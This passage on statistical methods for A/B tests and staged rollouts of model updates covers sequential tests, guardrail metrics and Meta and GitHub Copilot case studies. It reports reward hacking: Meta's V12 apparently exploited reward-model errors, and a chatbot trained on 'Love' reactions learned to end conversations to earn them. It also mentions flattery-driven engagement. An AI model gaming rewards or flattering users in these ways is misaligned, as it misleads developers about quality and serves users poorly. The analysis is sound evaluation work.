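Suppose the first look comes at 2,000 users per arm, with 5.0% of control users pressing thumbs-down. The developer would stop if the treatment arm's rate reached about 6.8% under Pocock's design, or about 8.6% under O'Brien and Fleming's.

Skovlund shows the same contrast by reanalyzing a ten-year breast cancer trial of the drug tamoxifen that had no interim analyses. With three looks at the data, the trial would have ended after four years under Pocock's design and after seven under O'Brien and Fleming's.

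Pocock's design is more sensitive early in the test but loses sensitivity at the end. With five looks, its power falls from 80% to 72% unless the maximum sample grows by about 20%. O'Brien and Fleming's design needs almost no extra users to maintain its power. For a rollout, Pocock's design is better for catching harm, while O'Brien and Fleming's suits a team that wants the option of declaring success early but rarely expects to use it.

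Both designs require the team to fix the number and timing of the looks in advance. In 1983, Lan and DeMets relaxed this with alpha spending, which treats the 5% false-alarm rate (called alpha) as a budget. The developer first chooses a function that sets how much of the budget may be gone by the time a share t of the planned data has arrived. A function that closely imitates Pocock's design is

α(t) = 0.05 × ln[1 + (e − 1)t].

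At each look, the developer calculates t and sets the threshold so that the total chance of a false alarm through that look equals α(t). *Sequential Analysis* gives an example with three evenly spaced looks and planned thresholds of 0.0226, 0.0217 and 0.0217. If the first look comes late, at 38.4% of the data instead of 33.3%, the thresholds become 0.0253, 0.0204 and 0.0216.

The timing of each analysis still must not depend on the results. Developers break this condition if they run an extra analysis because the dashboard looks worrying, which is when they are most likely to want one during a rollout.

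### Always-valid p-values and confidence sequences

Johari and colleagues solve this problem with an always-valid p-value. If the update has no effect, the chance that this p-value ever falls to 0.05 or below is at most 5%, no matter how often the developer checks or why they decide to stop.

The calculation starts from a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are if the update has an effect than if it has none. Since nobody knows the size of the effect, the method averages over a range of possible sizes, using a normal distribution centered on zero with standard deviation τ. Let d be the observed difference between the arms and V the square of its standard error. The averaged ratio is approximately

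Λ = √[V / (V + τ²)] × exp{τ²d² / [2V(V + τ²)]}.

The always-valid p-value is 1 divided by the largest Λ so far, or 1 if Λ has never exceeded 1. When the update has no effect, Λ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. The gambler has at most a one-in-20 chance of reaching $20, however long the game lasts. A developer who raises an alarm only when Λ reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

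The same calculation produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that the developer can update after every user. There is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals in a 95% confidence sequence contain the true difference. An ordinary 95% interval has that guarantee only for a single check at a planned time.

Suppose 10,000 new users join each arm every day, and each user scores 1 if they press thumbs-down on their first day. Before the test, the developer expects effects of around half a point and sets τ to 0.005. On the first day, 5.0% of control users and 5.7% of treatment users press the button. The table shows two ways the test could continue, with all rates cumulative:

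| Users per arm | Rate, old and new | Ordinary p-value | Always-valid p-value | 95% confidence sequence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.0%, 5.7% | 0.03 | 0.33 | −0.3 to 1.7 |
| 20,000, gap persists | 5.0%, 5.7% | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.01 to 1.4 |
| 20,000, gap shrinks | 5.0%, 5.3% | 0.17 | 0.33 | −0.4 to 1.0 |
| 40,000, gap shrinks | 5.0%, 5.1% | 0.52 | 0.33 | −0.4 to 0.6 |

With the always-valid p-value, the developer blocks the update on the second day if the gap persists and lets the test continue if it shrinks. An ordinary test would have led the developer to stop on the first day in both cases.

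A developer can also use a confidence sequence as a non-inferiority test and check it at any time, but showing non-inferiority this way takes more users. If the gap stays at 0.1 points, the upper end of the sequence drops below a margin of 0.5 points at about 56,000 users per arm, compared with about 23,000 for an ordinary interval in a single planned analysis.

That ratio fits what Johari and colleagues found in more than 40,000 past experiments on a commercial platform. The sequential test sometimes needed two to three times as many observations as a fixed test planned with perfect knowledge of the effect size. When they assumed the planner had misjudged the effect by 30% or 50%, the sequential test usually finished sooner. All three researchers worked for or advised Optimizely, which sells A/B testing software, but the logic doesn't depend on whose data they used, because a fixed test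 can't stop early when an effect is larger than expected.

In the researchers' simulations, a tenfold error in τ added less than 5% to the average length of a test. For chatbots, two conditions matter more than the choice of τ. Each user's outcome must be final when it enters the calculation, which is why the example scores only the first day. The formula also relies on a normal approximation, which is unreliable when only a handful of users in each arm show a rare behavior.

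Companies already offer these methods as standard tools. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes an Adobe service that uses confidence sequences so that customers can monitor tests continuously.

### Sequential tests of software releases at Netflix

Netflix runs a small A/B test, called a canary test, on a new release of its apps and uses sequential testing to catch faulty releases. Lindon and colleagues compare the full distribution of a metric in the two arms because an average can hide harm. The average delay between pressing play and seeing the video could be the same in both arms even if some users on slow connections waited far longer with the new release. A chatbot's average response time could hide the same problem.

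For every possible waiting time, the test compares the share of users in each arm who waited no longer than that. It puts a confidence sequence around each share, using a formula by Howard and Ramdas. With n observations in an arm, the sequence extends to either side of the observed share by

ε = 0.85 × √{[ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)] / n}.

Each arm gets half of the total alpha, and the test raises an alarm when the two arms' sequences no longer overlap at some waiting time. With one response time from each of 10,000 users per arm and a total alpha of 0.05, the observed shares must differ by about 5.7 points for an alarm, as when the share of users waiting more than ten seconds rises from 10% to just under 16%. With a million users per arm, a difference of 0.6 points is enough. Without an alarm, the test ends once the data show that any difference is smaller than a tolerance set in advance.

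In one Netflix release, the test detected longer play delays after about 65 seconds, at a significance level of 0.01. The median delay had risen by somewhere between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another release, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier approach, which used fixed tests, would have taken 30 minutes or more.

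Lindon and colleagues also simulated 100 experiments with no difference between the arms, checking after every pair of observations up to 5,000 per arm. Two standard fixed tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the experiments, while the sequential test raised none.

The two releases show how fast the method can be, but two successes are little evidence of how often it misses a regression. Both faults also affected events that happen constantly across Netflix, and the test takes longer on a rarely used device because data arrive slowly. A model update that crashes or slows down should be just as easy to catch on a busy chatbot, but an update that makes the model start giving bad advice may produce no measurable event in the first minute.

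### Many metrics at once

If a developer tests 20 independent guardrails at the 5% level, a harmless update has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of triggering at least one false alarm. Chatbot metrics are correlated, since a user who gives an answer a thumbs-down may also regenerate it, so the real chance would be lower but still well above 5%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 guardrails, each p-value would have to fall below 0.0025. This makes every guardrail less sensitive. In the earlier test with 10,000 users per arm, the chance of catching a rise in the thumbs-down rate from 5.0% to 5.7% would drop from about 60% to about 20%.

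Johari and colleagues prove that the correction also works with always-valid p-values. If the 0.7-point gap persisted, the developer would need about 33,000 users per arm to block the update, instead of just under 20,000.

When an update must pass a non-inferiority test on every guardrail, the significance level needs no correction for the number of tests. An update that is worse by the full margin on one guardrail has at most a 2.5% chance of passing them all, however many there are. But each added guardrail gives a harmless update another chance to fail. If ten independent guardrails each have 80% power, a harmless update passes all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

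Spotify's decision rule, which Schultzberg and colleagues set out in full, combines both kinds of test. A team should ship a change only if:

1. at least one success metric is significantly better;
2. every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test;
3. no success metric, guardrail metric or additional "deterioration metric", such as the share of users who experience a crash, is significantly worse;
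4. no quality check, such as the test for a sample ratio mismatch, fails.

A guardrail can pass the second condition and fail the third, as the thumbs-down rate would in the earlier example with a million users per arm. Spotify's rule would then block the update. Schultzberg and colleagues see this overlap as protection against teams that set their margins too loosely.

The rule assigns each test its own error rates. Let S be the number of success metrics, G the number of guardrails, D the number of additional deterioration metrics, and Q the number of quality checks. Let α be the acceptable chance of shipping a useless change, β the acceptable chance of rejecting a good one, and α₋ the total false-alarm rate for deterioration and quality tests. Each success metric uses a threshold of α/S, each non-inferiority test uses α, and each deterioration or quality test uses α₋/(S + G + D + Q). The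 team then plans the sample so that each success and non-inferiority test has a chance of missing its target of only

β* = (β − α₋) / [(1 − α₋)(G + 1)].

With ten guardrails, β = 0.20 and α₋ = 0.05, β* is about 0.014. Each test therefore needs 98.6% power, which takes about 2.2 times as many users as 80% power.

Schultzberg and colleagues simulated the rule with five independent success metrics and five independent guardrails, and counted how often a team would ship:

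| Design | Change with no effect | Change that improves every success metric and harms nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 4.7% | 25.5% |
| Stricter significance thresholds only | 1.6% | 32.3% |
| Spotify's corrections | 4.2% | 85.9% |

Without the larger sample, teams would reject about three in four good changes. But Spotify's formula assumes the worst case. When the simulated metrics were almost perfectly correlated, teams shipped the good change 95% of the time, so they had enrolled more users than they needed.

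Schultzberg and colleagues caution against dropping a guardrail because it would require too large a test, which teams are often tempted to do. They argue that people who leave a metric out of the formal rule often still consider it when they decide, so the error rates no longer describe the real decision. As a compromise, they suggest that the company watch a few important metrics for significant deterioration without setting a margin.

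### What each stage of a rollout can detect

Take a chatbot with a million weekly users and a rollout that moves through 1%, 5%, 20% and 100%. At each stage before the last, an equally large control arm keeps the old version. The table gives the smallest harm that a single test of one metric would catch 80% of the time:

| Stage | Users per arm | Thumbs-down rate, normally 5% | Behavior normally shown by 0.07% of users | Weekly return rate, normally 60% |
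|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | rise of 0.9 points | 3.2 times as common | fall of 1.9 points |
| 5% | 50,000 | rise of 0.4 points | 1.8 times as common | fall of 0.9 points |
| 20% | 200,000 | rise of 0.2 points | 1.4 times as common | fall of 0.4 points |
| 100% | no control arm | no comparison | no comparison | no comparison |

A Bonferroni correction for 20 guardrails would make these detectable differences about 40% larger. At the first stage, 99% of users are still on the old version, and expanding the control arm to include all of them would make the detectable differences nearly 30% smaller.

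The developer also has to divide the alpha budget between the stages. If the 20% stage completes the planned data, the first stage provides 5% of it and the second brings the total to 25%. This assumes that the arms grow in proportion, since uneven growth can bias the pooled comparison. Under the Pocock-like function, only 0.4 percentage points of the 5% budget would be available at the first stage, and a total of 1.8 by the end of the second.

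That allocation is too strict at the first stage for a guardrail, because an alarm there protects the most people. The developer could instead decide in advance to allot a third of the budget to each stage, which would raise the first threshold from about 0.004 to 0.017.

Adding users to each arm doesn't shorten the time needed to measure a slow metric. Suppose a rollout starts on Monday, moves up a stage each day, and reaches everyone by Thursday. The weekly return rate of Monday's users isn't available until the following Monday. By then the control users have been on the new version for four days, so they no longer serve as a control.

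The team therefore needs to hold the rollout at some stage until its slowest guardrail has produced a result. The best stage is the smallest one with enough statistical power. Detecting a one-point fall in the return rate takes about 38,000 users per arm, so the team can wait at 5% and avoid exposing another 150,000 people. The hold would last about two weeks, because some weekly users won't open the app until the end of the first week and each then needs a full week to return. The team doesn't need to wait for results on crashes and response times, which a sequential test can monitor from the first minute.

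### Automatic rollback or human review

When a guardrail fails, software can restore the old version immediately, or people can review the evidence first. Automatic rollback makes sense for crashes, errors and severe delays, because the harm is obvious and every minute of discussion exposes more users. It also requires keeping false alarms low. Suppose one update in ten is harmful, and the software rolls back any update that fails at least one of 20 independent guardrails, each tested at the 5% level with no correction for multiple tests. Even if it caught every harmful update, about 85% of its rollbacks would remove harmless ones.

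Other metrics need interpretation. For example, thumbs-down ratings might rise because the new model refuses dangerous requests that the old one answered. Spotify tells its customers that a guardrail regression requires a decision and doesn't automatically mean the experiment failed. Skovlund likewise suggests treating statistical stopping rules in medicine as guidelines, since doctors must also weigh side effects and current clinical knowledge.

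The video app Kuaishou uses both approaches. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system in which language model agents propose changes to the app's recommendation software, write the code and run the A/B tests. In three weeks, the agents turned 374 ideas into ten changes ready for launch. Each change must run on limited traffic for a minimum period, and the system halts the rollout if monitoring detects instability. Severe deterioration in a guardrail metric blocks a change, and moderate deterioration sends it to human review. Some metrics are only for observation.

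A chatbot developer could borrow these tiers, but Kuaishou's guardrails are not strict limits. The system combines several business objectives into one score, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. Reviewers can also approve a change with a moderate guardrail failure if its benefits are large enough. That may be reasonable when trading one kind of viewing time for another, but more daily use shouldn't offset a rise in harmful answers to people in distress.

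For ambiguous metrics, a developer can automate a pause instead of a rollback. The software stops adding users to the new version while people read conversations from both arms. A false alarm delays the rollout by a few hours or days, and a real harm affects only users in the current stage. If the harm could be serious, the safer default is to restore the old version during the review.

The people who built an update may be too eager to explain away a bad result. According to Skovlund, many groups that run cancer trials give interim results to a separate monitoring committee, which recommends whether to stop the trial. A developer could similarly let someone outside the product team decide whether a paused rollout resumes.

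## Published A/B tests of model updates at Meta and GitHub

Most of the updates in the examples so far were invented, but two reports describe long series of tests on real ones. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers the language model behind Meta's social chat characters. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams, 2026) covers the model that suggests edits as developers type.

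Both teams measured how much people used their products, but for different purposes. Meta wanted users to chat more, so usage was its success metric. The Copilot team wanted to replace several models with a single model without making the suggestions worse, so most of its usage metrics were guardrails.

### Meta's engagement tests

Users can create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta opened the service to the public in July 2024 and released eight more versions of the model, V8 to V15, over the next eight months. Meta ran a seven-day A/B test of each version, typically with 10% of traffic in each arm.

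The team judged each version mainly by two metrics. Engagement breadth measures how regularly people use the characters:

breadth = average over all users of (days active / days in the test).

A user who is active on three of the seven days scores 3/7. Engagement depth measures how much people do, such as how many messages they send, and leaves out anyone who did nothing:

depth = total engagement / number of users with any engagement.

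The lift is the percentage by which the treatment arm exceeds the control arm.

Because depth ignores inactive users, it can rise when a new version drives people away. Suppose 250 people send 4 messages each in a week and another 250 send 36 each, for an average depth of 20. If half of the light users leave, depth among the remaining 375 people rises 27%, to about 25.3, even though the total number of messages falls 5%. Breadth would fall in this case, so teams need to read the two metrics together.

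| Version | Breadth lift, with 95% interval (%) | Depth lift, with 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4 (−1.7 to 1.0) | 3.5 (−0.8 to 8.0) |
| V9 | 1.7 (0.7 to 2.8) | 1.4 (−3.0 to 6.0) |
| V10 | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 3.8 (0.4 to 7.3) |
| V11 | 4.5 (3.5 to 5.5) | 18.2 (15.8 to 20.7) |
| V12 | 0.05 (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9 (−5.6 to −0.2) |
| V13 | 2.1 (1.6 to 2.7) | 19.4 (17.2 to 21.7) |
| V14 | 8.8 (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2 (7.4 to 15.2) |
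| V15 | 0.4 (−0.1 to 0.9) | 5.0 (4.0 to 6.0) |

The best results were V14's 8.8% lift in breadth and V13's 19.4% lift in depth. If users averaged two active days a week, an 8.8% lift would add about one active day per user every six weeks.

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions improved both metrics, but the figures in their appendix show only six, because V8's breadth fell slightly, by an amount well within chance variation. Four versions (V10, V11, V13 and V14) improved significantly on both metrics.

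Some of the gains came from new features rather than better conversation. V9 was the first version to let users ask for images, and the team measured a 1.7% lift in breadth from that feature, which accounts for V9's entire gain. The tests also varied in precision. V14's interval for breadth is more than four times as wide as V15's, so if users behaved about as variably in both tests, V14's test had roughly a twentieth as many people. V14's interval still lies entirely above every other version's.

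Neither metric could reveal a harmful reply unless the reply changed how much people chatted. To check safety, Meta used automatic classifiers to screen characters, prompts and responses, and required each new version to pass an automated evaluation and a red-teaming review, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. The team also used fixed sets of prompts to track needless refusals, preachy answers and failures to stay in character. But Nie and colleagues describe no guardrail metric for the A/B tests, so a version that kept people chatting by flattering them would have looked like a success. A seven-day test also can't show whether more frequent use benefits the user.

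### Version 12 and the 65% ceiling

V12, which Meta released in November 2024, was the one clear setback. Breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%, which means people came back about as often as before but did less while they were there.

One of the team's offline measures had given the opposite result. Meta trains its chat model with reward models, which learn from people's past choices to predict which responses people will prefer. The chat model learns to write responses that a reward model scores highly, and the team also uses reward models to evaluate the finished version. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the new version's response higher than the old version's. On prompts from user traffic, V12 had a win rate of 70.7%, the highest of any version. On prompts from internal traffic, its win rate was only 43.7%.

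A reward model only approximates what people like, and training a chat model against it for too long can lead the chat model to exploit the reward model's errors. Nie and colleagues conclude that this happened to V12. Afterward, the team decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, and to treat a large gap between the two kinds of traffic as a warning.

The evidence for the 65% ceiling is thin. V11 had a win rate of 66.5% on user traffic and did very well in its A/B test. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 stayed within the limit, but their appendix lists a win rate of 68.1% for V14, which had the largest lift in breadth. Under a second reward model, which compares two responses side by side, V14's win rate is 64.0% and V12's is 66.8%. The ceiling falls between these two rates, but they are less than three points apart.

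The gap between the two win rates is a better warning sign. It was 27 points for V12 and at most 11 for any other version. But only one of the eight versions failed, so the team can't know whether the next failure will show the same pattern. The A/B test was more reliable because it measured what users did, and it showed the decline within a week.

### GitHub Copilot's guardrail scorecard

Copilot's older system for suggesting edits used three models. One completed code at the cursor, another proposed changes to nearby lines, and a third proposed changes farther away. The team replaced them in two phases. Phase 1 merged the two editing models, and Phase 2 added completion to the merged model.

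For each experiment, the team drew a new random sample of users of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, and split them equally between the arms. Most experiments lasted at least seven days, some lasted 14, and the shortest lasted five. None of the reported experiments had a sample ratio mismatch. The team named its target metrics before each experiment and used these measures as guardrails:

- **Accepted, dismissed and ignored suggestions:** the average number of each per user. An ignored suggestion is one that the developer neither accepts nor explicitly dismisses.
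- **Accepted and retained characters:** the average number of characters that a user accepts and has not reverted after 30 seconds or five minutes.
- **Recurring engagement:** the share of users who accept a suggestion on at least two different days.

These metrics are most useful together. A model that shows more suggestions will probably get more acceptances, but it will also interrupt people more often, which should raise dismissals. Counting retained characters avoids crediting a model for code that developers accept and then delete.

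A candidate could ship only if it achieved its intended improvement and no guardrail became significantly worse. This simple rule lets harmful updates through when a test is small. The Copilot team acknowledges the problem and treats a clean scorecard as necessary but not sufficient. It also checks the width of the confidence intervals and delays a release if the results are too uncertain to rule out a regression. Bad results from internal testing can also stop a release.

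The table gives the percentage change in each metric, with the half-width of its 95% confidence interval. Phase 1 compares the merged editing model, still working alongside the completion model, with the original three models. Phase 2 compares the fully unified model with the system from Phase 1.

| Metric | Phase 1 | Phase 2, new model only | Phase 2, new model and editor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
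| Accepted suggestions | −2.6 ± 9.4 | +2.9 ± 7.5 | +4.4 ± 7.4 |
| Dismissed suggestions | +16.0 ± 19.1 | +12.2 ± 12.2 | −10.1 ± 9.9 |
| Ignored suggestions | +3.4 ± 8.5 | +9.3 ± 6.9 | +5.6 ± 6.1 |
| Characters retained after 5 minutes | +1.3 ± 9.6 | −11.6 ± 7.8 | −2.4 ± 6.0 |
| Recurring engagement | −2.5 ± 4.3 | +2.0 ± 4.0 | +2.9 ± 2.5 |
| Time until a suggestion appears | −6.8 ± 2.0 | −10.8 ± 1.6 | −11.0 ± 1.1 |

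### Phase 1: faster, with wide uncertainty about quality

Phase 1 achieved its aim. Suggestions appeared 6.8% sooner, and the model produced 58.9% fewer output tokens, the pieces of text it generates one at a time. No guardrail metric became significantly worse.

The experiment measured the guardrails much less precisely than speed. The interval for dismissed suggestions runs from a 3% fall to a 35% rise. With that much noise, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in dismissals only if the true rise was at least about 27%.

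If the team had used non-inferiority tests with a 10% margin on every guardrail, the two retained-character measures and recurring engagement would have passed. Accepted, dismissed and ignored suggestions would all have failed, because their intervals include a worsening of more than 10%. The results therefore support the claim that the new system was faster, but leave open whether it annoyed developers somewhat more often.

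### Phase 2: a fall in dismissals that may be chance

The team began Phase 2 by removing the completion model and relying on the merged editing model instead. Accepted suggestions fell by 22.5% (± 11.2), and characters retained after 30 seconds fell by 19.0% (± 11.7). The guardrails worked as intended here because the harm was large enough to detect despite the noise. The team then went back to train the model on completion.

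The retrained model still did worse when the team tested it without changing the editor. Developers dismissed 12.2% more suggestions and kept 11.6% fewer characters after five minutes. The team then changed how the editor displays suggestions. The most important change stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing in another form.

With the editor changes, dismissals were 10.06% lower than under the old system (p = 0.045). The team measured 12 metrics, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to about 0.004. The improvements in speed are still significant at that threshold, but the fall in dismissals and the rise in recurring engagement (p = 0.022) are not.

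The correction also doesn't account for the team having tested ten candidates in Phase 2. The team used the same experiments to choose the model it shipped and to report that model's results. If all ten candidates had the same true dismissal rate as the old system, and each test was as noisy as the last one, the candidate with the best result would, on average, appear to reduce dismissals by nearly 8%. The team didn't choose on dismissals alone, so the real bias is probably smaller. A new experiment on the chosen model would have removed it.

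Even if the fall in dismissals is real, the new model may not have caused it. In a separate comparison with the same model in both arms, stopping ignored suggestions from reappearing cut dismissals by 22.4% (± 8.9). That comparison used the same treatment group over the same period, so the two results can be combined. They imply that without this editor change, the new system would have drawn about 16% more dismissals than the old one. The estimate is imprecise, but it is consistent with the 12.2% rise in the test of the model alone. A guardrail on the whole product can therefore pass even when the model has got worse, and the regression could appear later if a redesign of the editor undoes the change.

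### Placement errors that the experiments missed

In the second round of Phase 1 experiments, two candidates met the quantitative criteria, with good benchmark results and no significant harm in the A/B tests. Internal testers then found that the models made suggestions too often, duplicated code and put new lines in the wrong place. For example, if a developer was adding a password field after the email field throughout a file, the model might write the correct line but insert it before the email field. Neither the offline benchmarks nor the online experiments had caught these placement errors.

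The noise in the dismissal metric helps explain why. Suppose developers normally dismiss 5% of suggestions, and the new model misplaces one suggestion in 200 that they would otherwise have kept. Even if they dismissed every misplaced suggestion, total dismissals would rise by only about 10%. An experiment as noisy as the final Phase 1 test would detect that increase less than one time in five, whereas a tester can recognize a misplaced line the first time it appears.

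The team turned these discoveries into a benchmark of 19 cases, each with examples of desired and undesired responses. A language model judge marks each response as a pass or a fail. The team also collected 355 corrected examples of the placement error, used each one five times in training, and added a separate grader to penalize the error. The final Phase 1 model passed all 19 cases, but this is weak evidence of general quality because the team had used the same cases to select the model.

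The final Phase 2 model passed 18. The remaining failure, duplicated code, persisted in every version of the unified model that the team evaluated. This flaw would have been hard to see in an A/B test, but the benchmark revealed it, so the team had to decide whether to accept it. They judged its effect to be limited and accepted it in return for better completions.

The team also surveyed about 200 of the most active users in an internal test of the Phase 2 model. Of the 25 who replied, three thought the suggestions had improved and none thought they had become worse. With so few replies, the upper limit on the share of users who noticed a decline is still about 11%, assuming the respondents were typical. The respondents also knew they were taking part in an experiment.

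### Other published tests

An earlier test at Meta shows how a success metric can improve while the product gets worse. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users attach to about one response in a thousand. They gave this goal no weight in a baseline version, moderate weight in a second and high weight in a third, then compared the three in a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per arm.

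| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions, live | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score, offline | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye", live | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a Love reaction at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. In one example, the aggressive version kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. This version clearly performed best on Love reactions, but the separate helpfulness score and a reading of the responses revealed the problem.

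The smaller gain, from the moderate version, is also less certain than its p-value of 0.034 implies, because Han and colleagues assigned users to versions but analyzed the results as if every prompt were independent. If each user had sent ten prompts and reactions from the same user had a correlation of 0.05, the p-value would rise to about 0.08. The 28% gain would remain highly significant.

The rate at which developers accept a coding assistant's suggestions can understate a difference between models. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) compares Google's Gemini with a version fine-tuned for software work. Developers accepted blocks of code from the fine-tuned model 4.5% more often, but the survival rate of its code rose by 16.8%. *Diff Diffusion* (2026) reports a test of a new model for suggesting edits in a code editor. The new model was 39% faster, and the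 number of accepted lines per user rose by 9.6%, while the acceptance rate stayed about the same.

In the Gemini experiment, users in the control arm noticed that their model seemed worse, and some looked for ways to leave the experiment and get the fine-tuned model back. A chatbot developer could face the same problem. If such users succeed but the analyst still counts them in the control arm, the measured difference between the arms shrinks. Removing them from the data also biases the result, because it takes the most dissatisfied people out of only one arm. The usual solution is to analyze everyone by their original assignment and accept that the result understates the true difference.

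Effects on return rates can be tiny. *SERM* (2026), which describes a model that ranks search results, reports a 0.036% gain in 14-day retention with a p-value of 0.028. If about 60% of users normally returned, a simple comparison would need tens of millions of users per arm to detect a change that small. A test with 50,000 users per arm would be far too small to detect it.

Some published live trials provide weaker evidence than A/B tests. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a Meta tool that drafts fixes for problems raised in code reviews. Engineers applied 10.5% of the usable fixes from GPT-4o, 16.1% from a small Meta-trained model, and 19.8% from a larger one. The trials ran one after another, and the two Meta models became ready about two months apart, so a change in the code under review could account for part of the difference.

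### Do offline scores predict A/B results?

*Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) describes a common problem in which an update passes every offline benchmark and then shows no gain in an A/B test. Developers therefore need more live tests than they would if offline scores predicted the results.

The Copilot team checked how well its benchmarks had predicted the results of the 20 candidates that completed an A/B test. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the candidates in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and 0 if they are unrelated.

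The most promising benchmark runs the new model on recorded editing situations in which a developer had accepted a suggestion, rejected one or received none. A language model judge is given the outcome and predicts whether the developer would accept or reject the new model's suggestion. Candidates with a higher ratio of predicted acceptances to predicted rejections tended to have fewer dismissals in the live tests, with correlations of −0.71 in Phase 1 and −0.45 in Phase 2. The 95% intervals were very wide (−0.95 to −0.09 and −0.92 to 0.34) because each phase had only eight to ten experiments.

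Other benchmarks were worse at predicting how developers responded. Candidates with higher scores on a set of simulated editing tasks had more dismissals (correlations of 0.84 and 0.60) but hardly more acceptances. The benchmark may reward models for making more suggestions, whether or not developers want them. Scores on a code completion test correlated only weakly with retained characters (0.07 to 0.36). None of the correlations the team highlighted was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

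Han and colleagues found a much closer match. Across ten versions of Meta AI, the average score from their model of Love reactions correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in A/B tests. Even with so few versions, the 95% interval is roughly 0.80 to 0.99.

Several differences could explain the contrast. The score at Meta came from a model trained to predict the same reaction that the A/B test counted, while most of Copilot's benchmarks measured something else. Copilot's live results were also noisy, and noise weakens a correlation. Finally, the Copilot team used benchmarks to decide which candidates to test on users. If the weakest models never reach an A/B test, the remaining scores are closer together and the correlation looks lower than it would across all models.

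Meta's strong correlation may not hold for models trained directly on the Love score, since none of the ten versions was. Once a developer trains a model to raise a score, the score can stop predicting what users will do. This happened with V12, which had the highest win rate on user traffic of CharacterFlywheel's eight released versions. The correlation between win rate and the lift in breadth works out at about 0.50 across all eight versions, and about 0.85 without V12.

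Han and colleagues suggest using their score to block any model that would reduce Love reactions, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They warn that long-term outcomes such as retention are much harder to predict. Developers can therefore use an offline score to reject an obviously worse model before testing it on users, but a model that scores well still needs an A/B test.

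### Which tests companies publish

Companies choose which tests to publish and have reasons to prefer successes, so readers get an inflated idea of how much updates help. Suppose an update truly reduces dismissals by 5%, and the test is as noisy as Copilot's final experiment. The result would reach statistical significance only about 17% of the time, and the significant results would show an average fall of about 12.5%. If companies published only those results, the average published effect would be about 2.5 times the real one.

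Both main reports disclose unsuccessful tests. Nie and colleagues describe V12's failure in detail and give intervals for every released version. The Copilot team reports testing 24 candidates but plots results for only 20. It stopped the other four experiments early, mostly because interim results showed clear regressions. Leaving them out makes the candidates look somewhat better in the plot than they were.

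Even these reports present selected results. Meta runs A/B tests on promising changes to its training methods as well as on new versions. Nie and colleagues report a few of those tests, all showing gains, and don't say how many others the team ran. The claim that seven of eight versions succeeded covers only released versions, so it would exclude any that Meta tested and dropped. Both reports also give relative changes without the underlying rates, so outsiders can't calculate how many people a change affected. Han and colleagues removed the numbers from their plot of offline scores against live results.

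The most important missing evidence about guardrails is on failures that the tests didn't catch. A harm that no metric measures doesn't appear in the results, and a company has little reason to announce it unless users notice. OpenAI described the favorable test of its April 2025 GPT-4o update only after it had withdrawn the update. Published A/B tests can therefore show that guardrails sometimes catch regressions, as they did in Copilot's second phase, but not what share they catch. To estimate that share, researchers would need the results of every test a company ran over some period and a record of the problems that appeared after release.

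## Novelty effects and longer experiments

Meta tested each version of its chat characters for seven days, and most of GitHub's experiments were not much longer. After a week, many users are still getting used to a new model, so the difference between the arms may still be changing.

### Novelty and primacy

A novelty effect is a response that fades as users get used to a change. People may chat more with a new version out of curiosity, then return to their old habits. A primacy effect is the opposite, where users resist an unfamiliar version at first and its results improve as they adapt. A model that gives shorter, plainer answers might look worse than the old one for a week and better after a month.

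Suppose an update raises messages per user by 5% on the first day. The effect then falls by one percentage point a day until the eighth day, when it levels off at −2%.

| Day | Effect that day | Average effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5% | +5% |
| 4 | +2% | +3.5% |
| 7 | −1% | +2% |
| 14 | −2% | 0% |
| 28 | −2% | −1% |

A seven-day test would show a 2% gain from an update that reduces use in the long run. Even after four weeks, the average would show only half of the long-run loss. The team therefore needs to look at the daily effect as well as the average, and continue the test until the daily effect levels off.

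*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's news site msn.com that replaced a button opening the email site Outlook.com with one opening the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, but the difference in button clicks shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe that people kept clicking because the button no longer did what they expected. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying them further. A chatbot that misunderstood requests more often could cause a similar rise in messages, as users rephrased their questions until they gave up.

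### Measuring how users adapt

Users enter a test at different times, so a plot of the effect by calendar date can hide much of a novelty effect. In the worked example, suppose equal numbers of users first open the app on each of seven days and then use it daily. On the seventh day, users range from their first day with the new version to their seventh, and the effect across all of them is still +2%. A plot of the same data by days since first exposure shows the effect falling from +5% to −1%.

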